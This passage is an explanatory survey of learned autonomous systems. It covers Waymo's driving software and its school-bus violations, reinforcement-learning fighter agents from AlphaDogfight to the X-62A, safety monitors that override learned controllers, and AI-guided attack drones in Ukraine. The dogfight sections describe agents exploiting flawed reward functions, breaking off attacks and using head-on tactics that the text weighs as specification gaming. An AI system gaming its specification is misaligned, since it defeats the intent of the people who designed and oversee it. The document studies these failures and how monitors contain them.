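### How Waymo trains, tests and releases its driver

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving system built mainly from learned components. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the scene. Another, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

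Unlike a pure end-to-end system, this one also produces an explicit list of objects and road features as an intermediate step. An engineer can therefore check whether the car detected a bus, even if she can't read the network's parameters. Waymo considers this design essential. Its head of onboard software told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road has no refresh button (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

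A separate layer in the car checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as a "hard backstop" that tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws. But the layer also uses AI, so to enforce the law on school buses it would have to recognise that a bus is loading children. Waymo has not explained publicly why the layer did not stop the cars in Austin. The layer may not have covered school buses at the time, or may have misread the scene.

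Waymo changes the driver's behaviour in a cycle.

1. A learned model called the Critic searches the fleet's recordings for poor driving.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and adds them to the training data.
3. It retrains the driver, partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. It trains very large models first and then trains smaller ones, which can run in a car, to reproduce their behaviour.
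4. It tests the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.
5. After a safety review, it releases the new version to the fleet.

People therefore decide when the cars' behaviour changes, as with the fleet updates described in the first section. Waymo builds the driver, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, which may be a weakness. If that model tends to misread a stop arm seen from an unusual angle, the Critic may overlook the resulting violations, and the simulator may not reproduce the conditions that cause them. Outside reports, such as a school district's videos, do not depend on that model.

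### What the public record leaves out

Waymo says a learned component predicts the behaviour of other road users, so the change in August probably involved learning. Waymo did not confirm this in the recall filing. It also did not state whether the priority features were written rules or trained behaviour, or whether it fixed them with new code or new training examples. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty, although it gave an explanation elsewhere in the filing.

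The public knows even less about the later violations. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the decisions behind each violation and describe the role of remote staff. The agency has good reason to expect useful answers, because Waymo's system keeps more readable intermediate results than an end-to-end network would. But the answers may never become public. NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, and the published copy of Waymo's reply in that case has blank spaces after the agency's questions. For most of the school bus violations, outsiders can't tell whether a learned component, a written rule or a person was responsible.

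### A question sent to Michigan

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes the best-documented violation, which happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. It involved remote assistance, in which a person at a distance gives a driverless car information or advice while the car continues to drive itself.

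A school bus had stopped on a road with several lanes in each direction, its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

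The November software fix would probably not have prevented this. It made the car prioritize waiting for a school bus with active signals over getting out of the way, but the agent had just told the car that the signals were not active. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not describe what the agent could see, so the mistake may just as easily have come from a poor image or an awkward screen as from carelessness.

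The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado approved a computer's mistaken classification. In Austin, the car had stopped correctly, but a person's mistaken answer set it moving again. Adding a person to a decision can therefore make it worse, especially if the person has less information than the machine. One remedy would be to let a "yes" keep the car waiting but require a second person to agree with a "no" if the sensors still detected a stop arm. This would make some cars wait unnecessarily behind parked buses and would use more of the agents' time.

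### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent for confirmation first and waits for the answer. According to the account Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had little trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

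The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes, such as heavy traffic. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. It also found that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

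Remote assistance can become overloaded quickly, as the following example shows. Its numbers are invented because Waymo would not tell city officials how many remote agents it has per car. Suppose 20 agents serve 800 cars and spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car normally needs help once every 40 minutes, about 20 requests arrive each minute and agents can answer them immediately. Now suppose a power cut makes each car ask for help after every ten minutes of driving. The agents still need 20 minutes to serve all 800 cars once, so each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for ten, and half the fleet is stopped at any moment. Cars need help four times as often per minute of driving, but the time to get an answer has risen from half a minute to ten minutes.

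A small staff can handle a few unrelated problems at a time, but a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the jam looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, notes that stalled cars also blocked one another, so agents may have had to free them in the right order. He argues that a car should arguably count as level 3 if it pauses in a traffic lane until help arrives when a human driver would not. He also asks what would happen if a disaster cut the wireless links and the cars could get no help at all.

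Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there can cross junctions with fewer requests. This makes another jam less likely but removes a human check. Whether that is a loss depends on how often agents catch mistakes and how often they introduce them, as happened in Austin. Waymo has published neither figure.

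### Waymo's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less than human drivers. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) covers more than 220 million driverless miles to the end of March 2026. Compared with people driving in the same areas, the cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed and 82 per cent fewer that caused any reported injury. CleanTechnica mentions a later update covering 270 million miles.

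Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, whoever was at fault. It then uses crash rates for surface streets to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. On its data hub, Waymo gives the 94 per cent reduction as 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. A rate based on 3 crashes is imprecise. Even if the human rate were known exactly, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, or a reduction of 82 to 99 per cent. A reduction of 82 per cent would still be a large improvement.

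The comparison is more convincing than Tesla's because Waymo's cars have no supervising driver who prevents some crashes and no owner who switches the system off when the driving gets difficult. But Waymo did the analysis itself, although it publishes the underlying data files. Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Since June 2025, the hub has concentrated on the most severe outcomes, according to Waymo's release notes (2025). The crash figures also don't count cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

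### Safe on average, unreliable around buses

Encounters with stopped school buses make up a tiny part of Waymo's 220 million miles, and passing a stopped bus seldom leads to a crash. Waymo's overall crash rate would therefore hardly change whether its cars stopped for every bus or for none. Although the rate is good evidence of the risk of an average trip, it provides almost no evidence of how the cars behave around school buses.

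Measuring that behaviour requires dividing the violations by the number of stopped buses the cars met. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, but it is not public. The district's 24 violations would mean a failure rate of 1 per cent if the Austin cars had met 2,400 stopped buses by mid-January, or 10 per cent if they had met 240. Waymo told Axios (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025) that it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. That may well be true, given that five people drove past one bus in a single morning, but outsiders can't check it.

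Comparing cities does not help much either. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations, although Waymo has driven more than three times as far there as in Austin. The cars may behave better on Los Angeles streets, or Austin's cameras may record a larger share of violations.

Shared software also means that every car in a fleet can make the same mistake, whereas human drivers who pass a stopped school bus may each have a different reason. Waymo's filing listed all 3,067 vehicles as having the defect, so any of them could make the mistake in a similar scene. But one update can reach every car, and Waymo completed this one in under two weeks.

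Showing that an update has worked is harder. To be 95 per cent confident that the cars fail at fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. These would have to include buses seen from side streets, from behind and across several lanes. Simulation can supply that many encounters if the simulated buses are realistic enough. But the same visible mistake can have several causes. Correcting the priority features would not prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer, and a test of the car alone would not reveal that problem.

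Waymo could have made a more predictable correction by keeping its cars off the road while school buses were running. In November, the Austin school district demanded that it do so from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused. Its safety record offers some support for that decision, because passengers might have travelled with human drivers instead. By Waymo's figures, every 4.7 million miles shifted to human drivers would lead to about one more serious crash.

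But Waymo had driven only 15.8 million miles in Austin by March 2026, so a pause of a few weeks during school hours would have displaced far less than 4.7 million miles. The expected result would have been a fraction of one additional serious crash and several fewer cases of a car driving past children getting on or off a bus. Waymo might also have reduced the added crash risk by keeping cars away from bus routes only, instead of pausing all service. The average crash rate is therefore a poor argument against a short local pause, though a permanent or nationwide halt would be much harder to justify.

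### Answers to the four questions

Waymo specified the goal through training data, simulation rewards and features such as giving way to priority vehicles, and the public does not know which of these were written rules. Its engineers did not foresee that the new prediction method in the August release would clash with the existing priority features. NHTSA correctly inferred from one video and the fleet's mileage that there were probably more violations. Nobody in the cars could intervene. The agent in Michigan could have kept one car waiting but sent it on, and in San Francisco the agents had more requests than they could answer in time. Waymo could also halt the service, and did so during the power cut, but it refused to do so around Austin's school hours. It corrected the software across the fleet within eight weeks of the first known violation. Most of the incidents NHTSA has counted happened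 after that correction, and the agency has not yet determined why.

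## Fighter aircraft trained by reinforcement learning: from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

The self-play cars described earlier never left simulation, but military researchers have put reinforcement learning into a real aircraft. In August 2020, trained networks beat graduates of an F-16 instructor school in simulated dogfights (close-range air combat). In September 2023, other networks flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16. A person in the X-62A's cockpit has far less time to step in than Waymo's staff usually have, so more depends on prior testing and automatic limits.

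### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Before trying the idea in the air, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to know whether a program could learn to dogfight at all. It chose eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, to compete in the AlphaDogfight Trials. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the competition and built practice opponents, which DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*.

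Some of these opponents followed scripts. A scripted aircraft might brake sharply whenever an enemy closes in from behind, so the enemy overshoots. An engineer can read that rule and know when the aircraft will brake. The laboratory's strongest opponent had no script and learned by fighting earlier copies of itself. Developers call either kind of program an agent.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023) describe Lockheed Martin's agent in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The agent flew a detailed simulation of an F-16, setting the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second. The simulator gave it the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise.

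The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

where d is the distance in feet. At 500 feet this comes to 1, and at 2,900 feet to 0.04, so one second of accurate aim at the shortest range did as much damage as 25 seconds near the longest. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or when it sank below 1,000 feet. A fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

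### Three specialists and a selector

An untrained agent almost never points its nose within one degree of a moving aircraft, so if it were rewarded only for damage, it might never earn a reward and never learn. Lockheed's team therefore relied on reward shaping to give its agent more frequent feedback. DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping can create loopholes, and that it can limit what an agent discovers because the designers have already written part of the solution.

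The team trained three separate policies, each with its own reward function.

- The control zone policy earned points for getting behind its opponent and pointing at it from there, a position that the opponent can do little to escape. Fighter pilots helped to design this reward.
- The aggressive shooter earned more for aiming at close range than at long range.
- The conservative shooter earned the same for aiming at most ranges and tried equally hard to avoid the opponent's aim at all of them.

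The two shooters lost points at every step according to how far their nose pointed away from the opponent. If θ is that angle in degrees, the penalty was

(θ/180)^(4/9).

An aircraft pointing straight at its opponent lost nothing, one pointing 18 degrees away lost 0.36 points, and one pointing 90 degrees away lost about 0.73. Because this penalty term does not depend on which way the opponent is facing, both shooters learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

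A fourth network, the policy selector, chose ten times a second which of the three specialists would fly. The team froze the specialists before training the selector, so it learned only when to use each one. The combined agent, which Lockheed entered, outperformed the individual specialists. In 100 simulated fights against the conservative shooter alone, it won 62 and lost 26. Against the aggressive shooter, it won 65 and lost 16.

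The team also found that moving a frozen network to a different type of graphics chip changed its outputs for identical inputs by about one part in a million, probably because the chips round numbers differently. At 50 decisions a second, these differences grew and sometimes turned a win into a loss. To address this, the team trained the policies on rounded numbers. Predicting a learned agent's behavior from its test results therefore requires knowing what hardware it ran on.

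### Breaking off inside 800 feet

Lockheed's agent reached the final, where Heron Systems' agent beat it by 16 kills to 4. Lockheed's agent got in slightly more shots, but from farther away, where they did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and manoeuvre for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut caused this. The team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten to give the shooters more practice at aiming. Fights in training therefore rarely ended in the first exchange, so a good position for the second was worth having. In the competition, the first exchange usually decided the fight. The team had also not told the agent how much health its opponent had left. As a result, they write, they "inadvertently trained" it to give away near victories.

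The published formulas suggest another cause. The table compares the simulator's damage with the rewards that the conservative shooter and the selector received, as percentages of their maximum.

| Distance in feet | Damage per second | Reward for aiming at the opponent | Penalty when the opponent aims back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0% | 95% |
| 800 | 0.88 | 2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 50% | 100% |
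| 1,500 | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

The reward for aiming almost vanishes below 800 feet, where a shot does the most damage. In a head-on meeting at that distance, the agent had almost nothing to gain by aiming and a full penalty to avoid, so its reward function favored breaking off. The designers may have wanted to discourage collisions. If the published formulas are the ones the team used, someone could have predicted the weakness with a simple calculation before training began. Knox and colleagues found similar oversights in driving research.

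### Attacks that training rules forbid

After the final, Heron's agent won 5–0 against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. In a separate match, Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

Heron's agent owed much of its success to flying straight at its opponent and shooting as the two aircraft closed. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander explains that this was so effective against a person because most pilots have never practised gun attacks from the front, which training rules prohibit because the aircraft might collide. The pilot has about three seconds to aim, judge the shot, fire and avoid the other aircraft. The agent made 15 valid gun attacks over the five fights, and Banger made none. Banger survived the opening passes only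 in the last fight, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight.

Researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute had interviewed fighter pilots for their own entry, and the pilots described winning quite differently, as getting behind the opponent and staying there (GTRI, 2020). The researchers were also surprised that their agent had learned behaviour they had not taught it.

It is debatable whether the head-on attack was specification gaming. The scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe don't penalize collisions, and an agent with no life at risk has no other reason to avoid them. But a successful head-on shot is also a legitimate way to win a real fight. An air force might reject the tactic for a crewed jet and welcome it for a cheap uncrewed one. The reward function would have to reflect that difference, which the one used in 2020 did not do.

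Five wins against one pilot are also limited evidence of superiority. If the fights were independent, an agent that wins only 55 per cent of the time would still win five in a row about once in 20 attempts. The lopsided count of gun attacks suggests that the gap in skill was larger than that. But Banger flew wearing a virtual-reality headset, and the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which no fighter's sensors can provide.

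### Into a real cockpit

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, moved learned agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. Its computers can pass an agent's commands to the flight controls while two people sit in the cockpit. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) adds that engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily.

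So people could correct these agents much faster than Waymo corrected its fleet. But each flight tests one version of the software, so a good result in the spring is weaker evidence about an agent that engineers have since retrained many times.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The agents first flew defensively, then attacked, and finally met the other aircraft nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If that was their closing speed, as seems likely, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. A safety pilot who waited until that moment to take over would almost certainly have been too late.

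The Air Force has not said who won the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*) that the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but those simulations had no rules against exceeding the aircraft's structural limits. The team added such limits before the flights. The earlier simulated victories therefore overstate how well the agents would have done in a real aircraft. As with the missing penalty for collisions, an agent doesn't learn to respect a limit if training doesn't penalise it for exceeding that limit.

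The programme manager said the safety pilots never had to take over in the flights leading up to the dogfights, and Kohler reports that nobody used the safety switch during the dogfights. The War Zone also quotes a member of the programme as saying that the agents never broke the training rules. These results are encouraging, since Heron won in 2020 with a tactic that training rules forbid. But they come from the organisations that ran the tests, and they leave out what the aircraft's automatic protection did.

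### Safety trips

The X-62A has an older system between the experimental software and the pilots. According to The Air Current, its "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the learned agents. The school's chief test pilot credits it with keeping every test in the lowest risk category, even though he calls the agents "completely unproven robots".

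In run-time assurance, a separate monitor overrides a controller that is about to take the aircraft outside a defined safe region, so engineers don't have to understand the controller completely. The approach suits learned policies, which engineers can't verify by reading. The F-16 fleet already has a related system for human pilots. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

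Public accounts don't record whether a safety trip disconnected an agent during the 2023 flights. An agent that the trips repeatedly disconnected would be much less trustworthy than one that never approached a limit.

### A floor in the sky

A safety trip takes control away completely, which interrupts the flight and may be unnecessary. Researchers have developed gentler methods based on control barrier functions, which restrict a controller more tightly as it nears a limit.

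An altitude floor shows the idea in its simplest form. Let h be the aircraft's height above the floor in feet. The monitor allows any command that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a coefficient that the designers choose. Suppose α is 0.1 per second. An aircraft 500 feet above the floor may then descend at no more than 50 feet per second. At 100 feet, it may descend at 10 feet per second, and at the floor it may not descend at all. A pilot or agent that always descends as fast as the rule permits will follow the curve

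h = 500e^(−0.1t),

which puts it at 184 feet after ten seconds and 25 feet after thirty. It keeps getting closer but never goes through the floor. The monitor has no influence on climbs or turns, and it doesn't need to know why the aircraft is descending.

The guarantee holds only if the aircraft can do what the rule requires. With α at 1 per second, the rule would permit a descent of 500 feet per second at a height of 500 feet. Following the curve from there would require an upward acceleration of 500 feet per second squared, more than 15 times the acceleration of gravity, which no F-16 can achieve. Choosing limits that an aircraft can always obey is the hard part of the mathematics.

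### Guardrails with a human at the controls

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tackle this difficulty by keeping an escape route open. Their system, Guardrails, is for aircraft, unlike PlusAI's layer of the same name.

1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees.
2. It finds the smallest margin between that predicted path and any of the limits. A positive margin means that the aircraft still has a safe way out.
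3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup a larger share as the margin shrinks.

The command that reaches the aircraft is

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βm),

where m is the margin and β sets how late the system steps in. With an invented β of 0.01 per foot, the backup's share is less than 1 per cent at a margin of 500 feet, 37 per cent at 100 feet and 100 per cent when the margin is gone. The pilot keeps some control until then, whereas a safety trip would have removed all of it at once.

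In September 2024, the researchers tested Guardrails on the X-62A at 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot pushed towards a ceiling at 22,700 feet and then a floor at 18,700 feet. In others, the pilot flew towards an invisible boundary and kept rolling towards it. The researchers count all 14 test points as successes, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and on the right side of the boundary.

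The aircraft did exceed one kind of limit. The researchers had restricted the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g, and the measured load went over by fractions of a g. Guardrails had never commanded more than 4 g, but the aircraft's controls overshot the command because they are more complicated than the researchers' model assumed. The model treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and leaves out much else, and the proof that the aircraft will stay inside its limits applies only to that model. Engineers can allow for the difference between the model and the aircraft by setting the limit a little lower, provided they know roughly how large the difference is.

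Near the floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot and the backup pulled in opposite directions. Giving the backup more authority would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less. The system also intervened earlier than necessary.

On their own, 14 successes in 14 attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of almost one in five, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics and the model. The tests also don't show how well Guardrails would work with a learned agent. A hostile human pilot is a good stand-in for a reckless pilot, but an agent like Lockheed's can change its commands 50 times a second, which a person can't. In April 2026, the Test Pilot School installed another company's agent on the X-62A and tested rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits that their operators set (Kohler, 2026, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).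 The school has not published how often those rules were triggered.

### What an envelope leaves out

Limits of this kind guard against a learned policy behaving erratically in a situation that nobody tested. Whatever the network commands, the aircraft stays above the floor, inside the boundary and within its structural limits, as long as the model and the sensors are good enough. This is a much stronger assurance than any test score, and it still holds after retraining, so engineers can change an agent every day without proving the limits again.

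But an aircraft can obey every limit and still fight badly, for example by flying straight and level while an enemy shoots it down. Lockheed's agent would still have broken off its attacks at 800 feet even if it had stayed within a perfect safety envelope. A limit can even make an aircraft lose a fight, if the only way to escape a missile is a 5 g turn and the monitor allows only 4 g.

Engineers could add more limits in some cases. The rule against head-on gun attacks depends on the positions and headings of two aircraft, so a monitor could enforce it, and The War Zone reports that the X-62A's safety trips include protection against collisions as well as restrictions on weapons. Target choice is harder to limit because no instrument can measure whether an aircraft is hostile the way an altimeter measures height. In 2003, the Patriot batteries had written criteria for deciding what was hostile,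 and a friendly RAF Tornado met them. A monitor that blocks shots at friendly aircraft has to rely on the same kind of classification, and will fail when the classification is wrong.

### Missiles and live sensors

Since 2025, agents have flown the X-62A on tasks other than dogfighting. In a project called Have Remy, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. The agents trained in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, in the hope that real flight conditions would fall within the simulated range. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, where the students sat in a cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they would experience in flight. At least five agents then flew the real aircraft against simulated missiles in autumn 2025.

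Crew members told Aerospace America (2026) that they mostly saw what they expected, such as a roll followed by a hard pull, but sometimes they did not recognise the manoeuvre as missile evasion. When one agent needed to turn left, it banked right and pushed, whereas a pilot would have banked left and pulled. The push lifted the crew out of their seats as the aircraft swung through a wide outside turn into a dive.

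Such a manoeuvre might be a clever discovery or an accident of a simplified simulation. Outsiders can't tell, because the project has not published how often the agents escaped. Its participants stress that they were not trying to measure this, and that escape was impossible in some of the scenarios. They wanted to know whether an agent would fly a real aircraft as it had flown in simulation, and concluded that it did. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and describes monitoring software that compares an agent's flying with its simulated performance. The company could also reproduce an agent's behaviour in simulation after a flight and send an update to the aircraft within hours.

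If an agent reliably flies as it did in simulation, people can learn to anticipate its behavior by rehearsing with it, even if they cannot interpret its network. But they see only how it behaves in the situations they thought to simulate.

AlphaDogfight gave its agents perfect information, which was one of its most artificial features. In a second set of flights, which the Air Force dates to April 2026, an agent instead received data from a real infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts over eight flights, each time steering the X-62A into position behind or near a live T-38 jet. The company does not give the number of failed attempts, and an intercept is a simpler task than a dogfight against a pilot who is trying to win.

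### The Gripen and aircraft without a cockpit

European companies have run similar tests with a production aircraft. Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, controlled Saab's Gripen E fighter on three flights over the Baltic. Helsing (2025) says it develops such agents through self-play reinforcement learning. The fights took place beyond visual range, where pilots use sensors and missiles against aircraft they can't see. According to Airframer, the third flight varied the speeds, angles and starting positions, with a second Gripen as the opponent and a safety pilot ready to take over.

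Centaur flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to shoot, but did not fire the weapon itself. The pilot was therefore on the loop for the flying and in the loop for the weapon. How much control the pilot has over the weapon depends on how well they can check the agent's advice. At long range, the pilot knows the target only through the same aircraft sensors that supply the agent. The crew that shot down the Tornado were in much the same position when they approved their launch.

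The X-62A and the Gripen carry people who can switch the agent off, but the US Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, have no cockpit. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) lists General Atomics' YFQ-42A, Anduril's YFQ-44A and Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A among the aircraft that the X-62A's tests are meant to support. In 2024, the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand such aircraft within a decade. That year, the commandant of the Test Pilot School said that neither civil nor military authorities had a procedure for certifying learned agents in flight-critical systems.

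When the safety system on an uncrewed aircraft disengages the AI, there is no pilot on board to take over, so control has to pass to a simpler automatic controller or to a person on the ground, whose radio link an enemy may be jamming. The record of safety pilots never having to intervene is encouraging for uncrewed aircraft, but it comes from a test jet with a well-proven protection system and people ready to take over.

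### Answers to the four questions

Designers specified the goal through the simulator's scoring rules and their own shaped rewards, and later through structural limits and training rules. They could have predicted some behaviour from the reward formulas, such as Lockheed's agent breaking off at close range, but pilots did not expect the head-on attacks of 2020 or recognise some of the evasive manoeuvres of 2025. Rehearsing in simulators let crews foresee most of what the later agents did. Safety pilots could disengage an agent at any time, but at the closest point of a dogfight they may have had about a second to do so, so they had to rely on automatic limits for protection. Those limits can keep an aircraft within a set envelope, but they can't ensure that its tactics are sound or that it picks the right targets. Engineers corrected the agents by changing rewards, adding limits and retraining,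 sometimes within hours, and the published results suggest that the corrected agents flew safely. The Air Force has kept the outcomes of the 2023 dogfights secret, so the public can't judge how well the agents fought.

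## Drones that choose their own targets in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have both used cheap attack drones with learned software in the war, whereas the learned agents on the X-62A have fought only in tests, with a pilot ready to take over. These drones carry a recogniser, a neural network trained on labelled images to find objects such as trucks or people in a camera picture. The recogniser usually follows a target that a person has picked, but in a few cases it has reportedly picked the target itself. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that ten autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier.

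### Last-mile guidance and jamming

Many attack drones have a pilot, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio or through a fibre-optic cable. Others fly to coordinates entered before launch. The New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) describes another method, last-mile guidance, which both armies used before fully autonomous drones appeared. The pilot finds and selects a target on the video, and software then tracks it and steers the drone towards it, even if the pilot loses contact. A person still chooses the target but may be unable to call the drone off in its last seconds.

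Armies let software control those seconds largely because of radio jamming. A radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an enemy jammer of equal power is 1 km from it, the jammer's signal is 100 times as strong as the pilot's when it reaches the drone. The pilot's link is therefore likely to fail just as the drone nears a defended target. Onboard software doesn't need a radio link, so a jammer can't interrupt it.

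Stronger jamming forces an earlier handover from pilot to drone. If the link fails 500 metres from a truck, the pilot has probably seen the truck and selected it, but if it fails 10 km away, the pilot has not yet seen a target. The drone can then turn back, fly to fixed coordinates or look for a target by itself. An army that started with last-mile guidance can end up with drones that choose their own targets simply because its pilots lose contact sooner.

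There are other reasons to make drones autonomous. Drone pilots have become prime targets themselves, as Kramer notes, and a drone without a pilot puts no operator at risk. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, reports that visual guidance is cheap and small, and that developers can move it from one weapon to another.

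*Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), LB.ua's interview with a manager at a Ukrainian drone company, mentions the Bumblebee, a drone from a firm owned by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its software can pick out one target in a base and follow it until impact, with or without a pilot. A defender who can't jam the drone's link has to deceive its recognition software instead, and the interviewer asks whether dummy targets can do this.

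### The evidence from Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed the three civilians was a Molniya, which resembles a model aeroplane. On the afternoon of 6 July, it flew towards a gas station, hit a wall and exploded. The regional governor gave a slightly different early account in prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*, saying that the drone struck the station's grounds, killing two people and injuring nine. The death toll later rose to three: a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

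Ukrainian officials and drone experts told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and that the software would have chosen what to hit once it got close. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, gives the reasons for this conclusion. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the account than for others.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
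|---|---|---|
| Nobody steered the drone by radio | Officials found no control antennas and detected no radio signals from its group of about six drones | Little, if the officials are right |
| It navigated by sight | The onboard computer held images of the terrain | How well this worked near buildings |
| It chose its exact target | Officials say the code listed the kinds of object it would attack | Nobody has published the code |
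| It was heading for propane tanks | Tanks were among the listed objects | The drone never reached a target |
| It failed to get round a building | It exploded there | Why it failed |

Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the small computers inside. Nvidia, the chipmaker, confirmed that these were its Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the New York Times article. The public depends on what Ukrainian officials say they found in that wreckage.

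The missing antenna rules out that someone was piloting the drone by radio, but it does not prove that the drone chose its own target. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable needs no antenna either, although none of the accounts mentions a cable. Terrain images are not proof either, because a weapon can match its camera view against stored pictures to fly to a preset point without choosing a target. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, American Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1980s.

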